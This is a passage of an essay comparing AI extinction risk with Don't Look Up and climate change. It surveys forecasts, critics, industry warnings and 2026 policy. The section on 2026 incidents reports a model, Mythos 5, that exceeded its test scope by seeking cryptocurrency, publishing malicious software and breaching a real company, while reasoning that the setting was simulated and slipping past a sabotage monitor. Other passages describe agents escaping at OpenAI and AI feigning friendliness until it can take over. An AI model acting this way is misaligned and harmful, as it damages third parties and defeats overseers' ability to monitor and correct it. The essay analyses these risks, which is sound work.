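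Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can help. They imagine two forecasters who are equally good except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for events that are much less likely. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show which is better.

The number is that large because Narayanan and Kapoor score all the forecasts together, and rare events barely affect the total. Looking only at the 1% forecasts would be quicker. If none of 300 such forecasts came true, they were probably too high, because that would happen only about 5% of the time if 1% were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to something as different as human extinction.

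Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied under the article that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. AI Impacts argues similarly, in its defence of the surveys, that every policy relies on somebody's guess about the future, including a policy of going ahead as fast as possible.

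The reply shows that ignorance is no reason to wait, though it isn't a reason for any particular measure either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That rule is sensible for most laws, because a government that regulates too late can still learn from the damage. It is less sensible for extinction, and they concede that concrete evidence may come only when it is too late.

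In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends that policymakers also use tools for handling uncertainty that don't need probabilities. One simple approach is to ask which measures make sense across the whole range of estimates. A duty to report serious incidents is a small enough burden to be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. A long halt to AI development may look wise at 10% but far out of proportion to the risk at 0.01%, so anyone who proposes one has to argue about the probability.

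### What the 2026 incidents add

Researchers can observe existing AI systems, though not a superintelligence. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to attack a target machine and retrieve secret information. The model was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test, so it did have access.

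Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account on the main public repository of Python software and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

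Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the test from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first accepted the model's explanation, but now thinks the reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

Tegmark and Russell both argued that a machine would gather resources because they help with almost any goal. The search for cryptocurrency, though tiny in scale, supports this step of their argument, which until recently rested mostly on theory. Nobody told Mythos 5 to seek money, but it looked for some because the task seemed to require it.

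Anthropic found no evidence for other steps, namely goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordination between models or attempts to evade oversight. The exercises also told the models to attack something, which ordinary users don't ask them to do. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These findings come from the company that makes the models, though METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently.

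None of this settles how likely extinction is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a minute chance of extinction, but that this trend would describe today's technology, not the kind people fear. Likewise, Mythos 5's recklessness doesn't show that a far more capable successor would be reckless, or that it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

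The incidents haven't ended the argument because experts disagree about how likely they would be if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks incidents like these are certain in a world heading for one. If she thinks they are also 80% likely in a safe world, seeing them should raise her estimate to about 6% (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8)). If she thinks they are only 20% likely in a safe world, her estimate should rise to about 21%. Experts can therefore all revise their estimates correctly and remain far apart. Astronomers, by contrast, agree on which orbits a new measurement of an asteroid's position rules out.

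AI risk also differs from a comet in that an AI model can mislead the tools used to monitor it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated.

### Built on purpose

Brian Connelly objected that nobody caused the comet. His objection is even stronger when the comet stands for AI. Warming is a side effect rather than a product, while AI companies intend to build very capable AI, which several of their leaders say could be catastrophic.

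This affects what a probability of disaster means. A second reader of Normal Tech noted that an asteroid has a definite chance of hitting if nobody does anything, and that this is the number to plan with. Climate scientists can similarly describe a future without climate policy. AI has no equivalent baseline, because people have to build it. Companies also try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so it's hard to say what "no safety effort" would look like. People can still estimate the risk under stated conditions, as the 2026 panel did for slow and rapid progress, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are entirely useless here.

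AI also has real benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. In another of the institute's surveys, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected large gains in health and prosperity but almost none in life satisfaction. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how large a risk of extinction a benevolent planner should accept in return for faster growth. In McKay's film, only Isherwell would consider such a trade-off with the comet, and the film portrays him as a fool or a crook for it.

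People can often keep the benefit of fossil fuels without the hazard. For example, a Norwegian who buys an electric car can still drive to work. The two are harder to separate in AI, because customers want a machine that pursues its goals competently, and that competence is also what Tegmark fears. He hopes alignment will separate the benefit from the hazard.

### A comet without a rocket

Tegmark observed in 2023 that the film's scientists have a workable plan, but said his own field had "failed to develop a trustworthy plan" for aligning a superintelligence. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% in September 2026 and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

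This large difference from the film makes "Just look up" a weaker slogan for AI. Mindy wants people to look up so that they will demand a mission that exists. AI has no equivalent mission, so someone who becomes convinced of the danger can demand only more research and more time for it.

She can, however, demand that companies stop, whereas no demand can stop a comet. Tegmark seems to notice the problem, because in his last reply he drops the asteroid and writes that humanity is racing towards a cliff, with time left to slow down. The cliff suits his proposal better because people can avoid it by changing what they are doing.

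But a halt to AI development would have to include every developer if any one of them could create a superintelligence that kills everyone. Hirshleifer, who classed public goods by how people's efforts combine, had a third class for such cases, besides those that fit asteroids and greenhouse gases. In a "weakest-link" good, protection depends on whoever does least, as with a sea wall that each landowner builds along his own stretch. A country that ignores a climate agreement spoils part of the benefit, while one that ignored a halt to AI might spoil all of it. On the other hand, very few companies can train the most advanced models, which should make them easier to supervise than billions of engines and furnaces.

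AI researchers are divided about slowing down. In a 2023 survey by Grace's team, 35% said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly than it was then, and 39% said faster. In a different survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51% said AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, but four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and only 29% wanted to push ahead. Even if AGI is inevitable, people may be able to choose how long they have to prepare.

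### Sudden takeover or slow decline

An AI catastrophe could resemble the comet most in its sudden ending. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines familiar arguments about misaligned goals, self-improvement and resistance to being switched off into a story of sudden takeover. In this story, by the time people notice that they gave the AI a slightly wrong goal, it is intelligent enough to stop them from correcting the goal.

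Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the bleakest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stress that engineers train a modern AI until it performs well rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals nobody intended. In their view, a superintelligence like this would have little use for people and good reason to seem friendly until it could defeat them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but the first serious failure here would leave no one to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares think this outcome is easy to predict, but that its timing and route are not.

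If they are right, the comet represents the last day well but the months before it badly. Mindy knows the date and can watch the comet approach, whereas people might learn that an AI was hostile only after losing to it. Experts also don't know when such a system will arrive. The median expert on the 2026 panel expected AGI, under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it comes this century, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Such forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

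The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risk, a single overwhelming catastrophe like the comet strike, from accumulative AI risk. In her accumulative scenario, AI causes many smaller harms that would not be fatal alone, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Together they wear down a society's institutions until the society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

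*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes an AI risk that doesn't require a sudden shock. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, they need people less. A state that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, for example, has less to fear from a general strike. People could permanently lose all influence over their own future even if no AI plots against them and every step is sensible for whoever takes it.

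If either account is right, Bramesco's objection about pace applies to AI as well. A year's delay in climate policy adds about 0.02°C of warming, and one firm replacing its accounts department with AI contributes even less to humanity's loss of control. The firm may have no choice if its rivals have already done so. A government could follow President Orlean's plan to "sit tight and assess" for decades without any one decision looking reckless, and each generation would see whatever influence it had as normal. Climate scientists can measure warming, but there is no agreed way to measure how much control people have lost.

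A film about gradual disempowerment would be hard to make for the same reasons as one about slow climate change. It might end with comfortable people at home who no longer have any decisions to make.

The gradual accounts don't require AI to be superintelligent or hostile. But they assume that people would let it happen, even though voters would have years to notice and could still vote. Some of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a very large one occurred. The gradual and sudden accounts could both be true, since a society that has handed its power grid and army to AI would be easier to take over suddenly. Forecasters on both sides of the panel agreed that faster progress makes things worse because it leaves less time to adapt.

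The disagreement also affects how to read Tegmark's statistic. Two questions in the 2022 survey covered severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so some of the researchers he compares with astronomers may have been thinking of a slow decline rather than anything like an asteroid.

Climate change is closer to the comet in how well people understand the danger, and AI is closer in how bad the worst case is. AI also fits the mining plot better, because AI companies want the dangerous thing itself. Which fits better on speed depends on whether an AI takeover would be sudden.

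| | The film's comet | Climate change | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people know the probability | Calculated from its orbit, at 99.78% | Warming measured and explained by physics; local disasters less certain | Mostly expert judgement, with some evidence from present systems |
| Expert agreement | Independent astronomers confirm it | Over 99% on the human cause | Individual estimates from under 0.01% to 99.9% |
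| Cause | Nobody | A by-product of energy, farming and industry | Companies build it on purpose |
| Benefits of the hazard | Minerals that never reach anyone | Real benefits from fossil fuels, increasingly available without them | Real benefits now, and perhaps far larger ones later |
| Available remedy | One mission with an 81% chance of success | Many known measures that add up | Stopping is possible but needs cooperation; no trustworthy alignment plan |
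| Speed | Six months and 14 days, with a known date | Decades to centuries, with some abrupt changes | Sudden or gradual, with no known date |

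## How do critics of AI-risk warnings answer the comparison?

Few critics of AI warnings respond directly to *Don't Look Up*, apart from viewers who objected that a confirmed comet is very different from a conjecture. Most of the critics below were writing about AI companies or the news, so their arguments apply to the film only indirectly. Some say AI poses no danger equivalent to the comet. Some say warnings of such a danger distract people from harms that are already happening, including climate change. Others think the AI companies are behaving like Peter Isherwell, and several of the people most afraid of AI agree.

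### "There is no comet"

On 9 September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, that a more than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". She replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She took the warning more seriously than the hosts of *The Daily Rip*, the talk show in *Don't Look Up*, who joke about the comet. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), found it dismaying that journalists asked so few questions about where such claims come from.

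Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. Journalists assume that the people who build a technology know best how dangerous it is. The companies encourage this by presenting AI as something only the exceptionally clever men who build it can understand, and by treating technical progress as a law of nature. He thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities.

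Ball is right that people who build AI aren't experts in forecasting, and Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher when he resigned from Anthropic. But a warning can be true even if it serves the industry, and Ball's own history of the idea counts against his claim that the industry imposed it. He mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca, that these concerns go back decades and that he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

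In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and colleagues dispute that AI is a threat comparable to the comet. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI is doing none of these. They say a superintelligence would know that it depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would want to keep people alive. It could do without them only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making and the repair of power stations, and each of those steps would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

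If these critics are right, President Orlean's "sit tight and assess" is a reasonable policy for AI, provided someone does the assessing. But AI's dependence on people is weaker protection than it sounds. People depend on plants, yet they clear forests and grow the plants they need in rows. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a hostile superintelligence would seem friendly until it could win, it would pass every checkpoint without alarming anyone.

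The time between checkpoints might also be short. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) points out that in the board game Go, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. Go is an easy case, though, because a computer can play itself millions of times. A mine takes years to dig even if a genius designs it. Richards and colleagues' argument depends on robotics developing much more slowly than software.

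A checkpoint is also useless if nobody reports that AI has passed it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These agents were nowhere near able to run an economy without people, but outsiders still didn't hear about the escape for two months, until OpenAI disclosed what had happened at the end of July. In August the public learned that it had been worse than the company first implied.

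The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks the comet, superintelligent AI, can't be built, at least by today's AI companies. He writes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that many key innovations are missing. He dismisses the idea that AI models will discover these innovations themselves as an old Silicon Valley trope. A reader objected that early in 2026 the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had completely solved it. Solving a test isn't the same as being superintelligent, but Newport doesn't say which innovations are missing, so it's hard to tell whether the companies are getting closer to them.

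*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists predicted disasters that never came, such as the population bomb and peak oil. The list is a fair reason to distrust people who predict disaster in general, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction. Some disasters on such lists also failed to happen because people took precautions, as they did before Y2K.

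### Two kinds of asteroid

Richards and colleagues also use an asteroid as an analogy, but draw the opposite lesson from Tegmark's. They write that a large impact is a known threat to humanity, and that the world spends relatively little on preventing one because it is unlikely and there are more pressing problems, such as climate change. Tegmark imagines an asteroid that astronomers have already found heading for Earth, while Richards and colleagues mean one that nobody has found. Each response is sensible for the asteroid it concerns, so the comparison can't settle who is right about AI.

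John Schilling estimates that a comet the size of the one in Don't Look Up hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. A critic who wants to give AI the same low priority because the danger is improbable should think AI extinction roughly that unlikely. A book reviewer in The Spectator Australia (2025) goes further and includes asteroid strikes among the catastrophes "far more likely" than AI to destroy the planet. Even Yann LeCun's upper limit for the AI risk, 0.01%, is a hundred times higher than one in a million.

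In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that critics overlook a basic rule of safety: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it. As a very crude limit for AI, he suggests the risk people accept when they fly. That risk is around one in 10 million per flight, based on about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year. The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want to dismiss the danger.

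Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that you should believe in God however unlikely he is. They ask why anyone who takes the reasoning seriously doesn't want to outlaw AI chips or bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers would refuse to support such measures, and so don't believe in the danger. But a researcher could believe in the danger and still oppose bombing data centres because it might start a war.

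Price accepts that his rule would forbid almost everything if tiny probabilities counted, but he replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This won't persuade anyone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks those probabilities are guesses. His rule is a good reason to keep looking for the comet, which requires little sacrifice, but it helps much less in deciding whether to accept the large sacrifice of stopping AI research.

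### The wrong emergency

The technology writer Alexandra Samuel found it hard to get excited about hypothetical risks from AI while fire and smoke were choking large parts of North America. She calls the wish to prevent a robot takeover a "control fantasy" that appeals to people because they want to believe they can still avert that disaster. In the film's terms, climate change is the comet and AI warnings are a distraction from it, like the pop star's break-up that the morning show covers first. Richards and colleagues also worry that making the prevention of human extinction from AI a global priority would distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

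A columnist in The Spectator Australia also noticed the shift from climate warnings to AI warnings, and he dismisses both. He calls AI doom an "elite boondoggle" and says people began warning about it just as the market for "climate alarmism" collapsed.

Other critics focus on AI's present harms. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that doomsday talk encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets executives dominate the conversation. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind the extinction literature and want attention to shift from the worst possible outcome to how people build AI into society. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, mentions data centres and the use of AI in war.

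Tegmark replies that nobody would keep quiet about a real asteroid for the sake of the climate. This answers the claim that people shouldn't discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether discussing it has downsides, which is an empirical question.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument as a series of premises and found little evidence for the ones they examined. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were debating extinction, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Even if the fear had attracted some of the money, investors could have spent part of it on reducing present harms. One of the paper's seven contributors works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the reasoning.

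### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

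The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If warnings distract from AI's immediate harms, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of those harms. The table shows how those ratings changed. The values in the last column are corrected for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a result as possibly due to chance if its value is 0.05 or above.

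| Experiment | What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, 3,000 people in the US | AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May 2024, 1,500 in the UK and 1,500 in the US | How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | How large their impact would be | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024, 4,800 people in the US | AI's ability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
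| The same | AI's ability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| The same | How likely they are | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| The same | How large their impact would be | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms lower by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, the same question showed a small rise. The published P values suggest that the two results are about equally precise, so it is reasonable to average them. The average is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

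In the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. For individual readers, then, the distraction argument seems wrong, or the effect is very small. But participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. The main results also concern harms from AI, so they don't test Samuel's worry about the climate.

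The experiments also can't show what happens in a newsroom or a parliament. A reader can worry about both extinction and bias, but an editor with room for one AI story has to leave the other out, and a legislature can pass only so many laws a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda as an open question. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) describes the news media as agenda setters, so their choices could affect what the public worries about even if a single headline doesn't.

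Researchers could test the argument on newsrooms by checking whether stories about bias or surveillance became rarer in weeks when extinction was in the news. FAIR's count of American online stories about climate change peaked in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. AI warnings therefore can't have started the decline in climate coverage, though they could have deepened it since.

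The evidence on whether these warnings distract lawmakers is mixed. Britain's House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* At least some lawmakers were therefore alert to the danger of distraction. Lennard says that opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing just as the executives issued their warnings in September 2026. She finds the timing suspicious, but it also suggests that people could worry about immediate problems and existential risk at the same time.

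Richards and colleagues have a better argument about lawmakers, which is that some rules meant to prevent extinction could make present harms worse. This argument doesn't depend on attention. A law against publishing the inner workings of powerful AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make the models harder to inspect and help a few large companies keep their lead. Other rules, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, address both extinction and present harms. Governments have to assess these effects for each law, and surveys of readers can't settle them.

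### The companies as Isherwell

The clearest comparison between AI executives and Isherwell, the film's billionaire, comes from Shapira, who fears extinction and puts the chance of doom at 50%. He told David Sirota that the executives talk like Isherwell, then played a video that cuts between them. In it, a speaker says human-level AI is worth at least $15 quadrillion, and Isherwell's side values the comet's minerals at almost $140 trillion. The executives promise to cure diseases, while Isherwell promises to end poverty. The video also shows the scene in which Mindy asks what the trillions matter if everyone is going to die. Sirota said the scene satirizes conversations people are having now.

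Tegmark drew the same parallel in 2023. In Chatham House's *Q&A* (2022), Sirota said he hoped people who watched the film would find the idea of technology saving us "ridiculous".

Other critics make the same case without naming the character. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* (2026) states most of the argument, and the magazine asks why anyone lets ruthless private companies shape the human future. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes Altman as saying that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away", which resembles Isherwell's talk about the evolution of the species.

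The comparison fits well in some ways. The companies are building the hazard, expect to make a fortune from it, and say they are the right people to make it safe. In the film, no independent scientist reviews Isherwell's machines, and Newport accuses OpenAI of similar recklessness in the tests that led to the hacking in July. He likens the tests to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

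Newport thinks people at these companies sincerely believe that humanity's fate depends on winning the race, and therefore care less about the damage they do along the way. This resembles Tyler Austin Harper's description of Isherwell, the film's billionaire, as more a believer than a swindler. Newport's position is unusual because he accepts the comparison to Isherwell but rejects the comparison of AI to the comet. He wants the authorities to intervene because he considers the companies' technology, like the film's mining machines, dangerous in itself.

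Isherwell never tells anyone that the comet will kill them or asks for his project to be slowed. He says that his machines will work, and the president he finances tells people not to look up. AI executives, however, have publicly predicted disaster for years. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* (2026) finds it odd that founders now seem baffled when the public believes them.

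### Warnings as a business strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies advertise a future danger, which makes the harm they do now seem small and makes them seem like the only people who can control their creations. Kayser-Bril heads the journalism team at AlgorithmWatch, which reports on automated decision-making in Europe. He contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose American executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by saying that more research was needed. Other industries copied them, he writes, and even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of an accident.

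Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence about extinction in a speech, and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules American companies had written for themselves. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it.

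This is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out between the earlier documents and the speech, and it could have alarmed politicians on its own. The moratorium was also Tegmark's idea, not the industry's, and he was complaining at the time that companies avoided the subject because they feared regulation. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this at a secret meeting. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and used it.

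Krueger argues that the executives are scared of what they are a few years from building and desperate for something to defuse the race, though he allows that they may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the warnings of September 2026, which counts against the theory that doom is good for business. Fear may still help a company with regulators in the long run, but the warnings don't seem to have attracted investors that week.

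If Kayser-Bril is right, the executives are like an Isherwell who warns everyone about the comet to distract them from what he is selling. McKay's film has no such character. Accepting this account doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a real comet would distract people just as well as an imaginary one.

### Who has heard the warning?

Tegmark and Shapira both compare themselves to scientists nobody listens to, and in 2023 they had a case. Shapira plays a clip from a White House briefing that year that would fit in McKay's film. The reporter Peter Doocy quotes an expert's warning that without a pause on AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die", and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, answers, "Your delivery, Peter, it's quite something."

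By late 2026, warnings about AI were getting a much better hearing than Dibiasky gets in the film. Coxon's post had 110 million views, and his resignation brought him interviews on national television. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that the development of AI doesn't look very different from *Terminator*. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was an instant bestseller, praised by people as far apart as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress.

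The technology critic Paris Marx has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises AI companies' products. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking Marx, at a talk about Marx's new book, why protesters against data centres have so little to do with people who fear extinction. The audience laughed at the question. Wennerberg partly blames the people giving the warnings. He thinks the safety researcher Evan Hubinger announced the possible end of humanity as if it were a fun fact, while another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, buried a similar warning under dry qualifications.

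Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, thought that after the executives' appeals, the public quickly decided that AI was "a paper tiger". According to Capital Brief, the public took the founders at their word. Neither source supports its claim with figures.

Surveys show more clearly that people dislike AI than why they do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, fewer than half of Americans expected AI to be good for the country. Sirota told Shapira that in a recent poll, which he didn't name, big technology companies were the least popular and least trusted institutions in society. He thought electricity bills were part of the reason. Someone who hates AI because a data centre raised her electricity bill may not have heard of superintelligence. Americans surveyed by Hoes and Gilardi in June 2024 rated existential risks as the less likely kind, but that was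 two years before Coxon's post.

### Who has acted on it?

Governments have started to act, though cautiously. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under that rule, the public wouldn't have to wait two months to hear about an escape like OpenAI's. But the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and the law doesn't ban any kind of AI development.

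The American government has intervened more forcefully and less openly. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it doesn't create a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

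The June arrangement is a partial step towards the safety approval Tegmark wanted in 2023, but outsiders can't see what standard the government applies. The arrangement could also have little to do with extinction, since officials may just be afraid of hackers or China.

The companies have also taken limited action. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Nobody in the film gives up a profitable plan because of a test result. But delaying a release isn't the same as slowing research, and by November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company also had ordinary business reasons to hold the model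 back, since a model that deceives its users is a bad product.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, published another that called his company, Anthropic, "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. Tegmark, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster all signed, and by 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures. It is an accusation and changes nothing by itself, but it summarises well the complaint that the companies hear the warning, and even repeat it, but don't stop development.

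"Ignored" is therefore the wrong word for AI warnings in 2026. Price's example of the *Challenger* space shuttle is a closer comparison than the film because the decision-makers had heard the warning. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They argued for hours the night before the launch, and their managers at first agreed to recommend a delay. After NASA officials objected, the managers withdrew that recommendation. The launch went ahead, and seven people died.

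The *Challenger* engineers had designed the system, knew which part would fail, and were asking for a delay until the weather was warmer, whereas people who warn about AI disagree about what might fail, and some want a halt with no obvious end. Officials who respond to these warnings by requiring incident reports may be avoiding the problem, or may be judging uncertain evidence fairly.

People can support some measures whatever they believe about extinction. Sirota wants at least a pause in building data centres, and told Shapira that people can support one out of concern about jobs, energy, the environment or the end of the world. He also thinks states must stay free to regulate AI, and was pleased that the Senate had voted overwhelmingly against taking that power away from them. Newport, who sees no comet-like threat from AI, wants the government to step in because he thinks the companies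 are "far too weird" to behave reasonably on their own.
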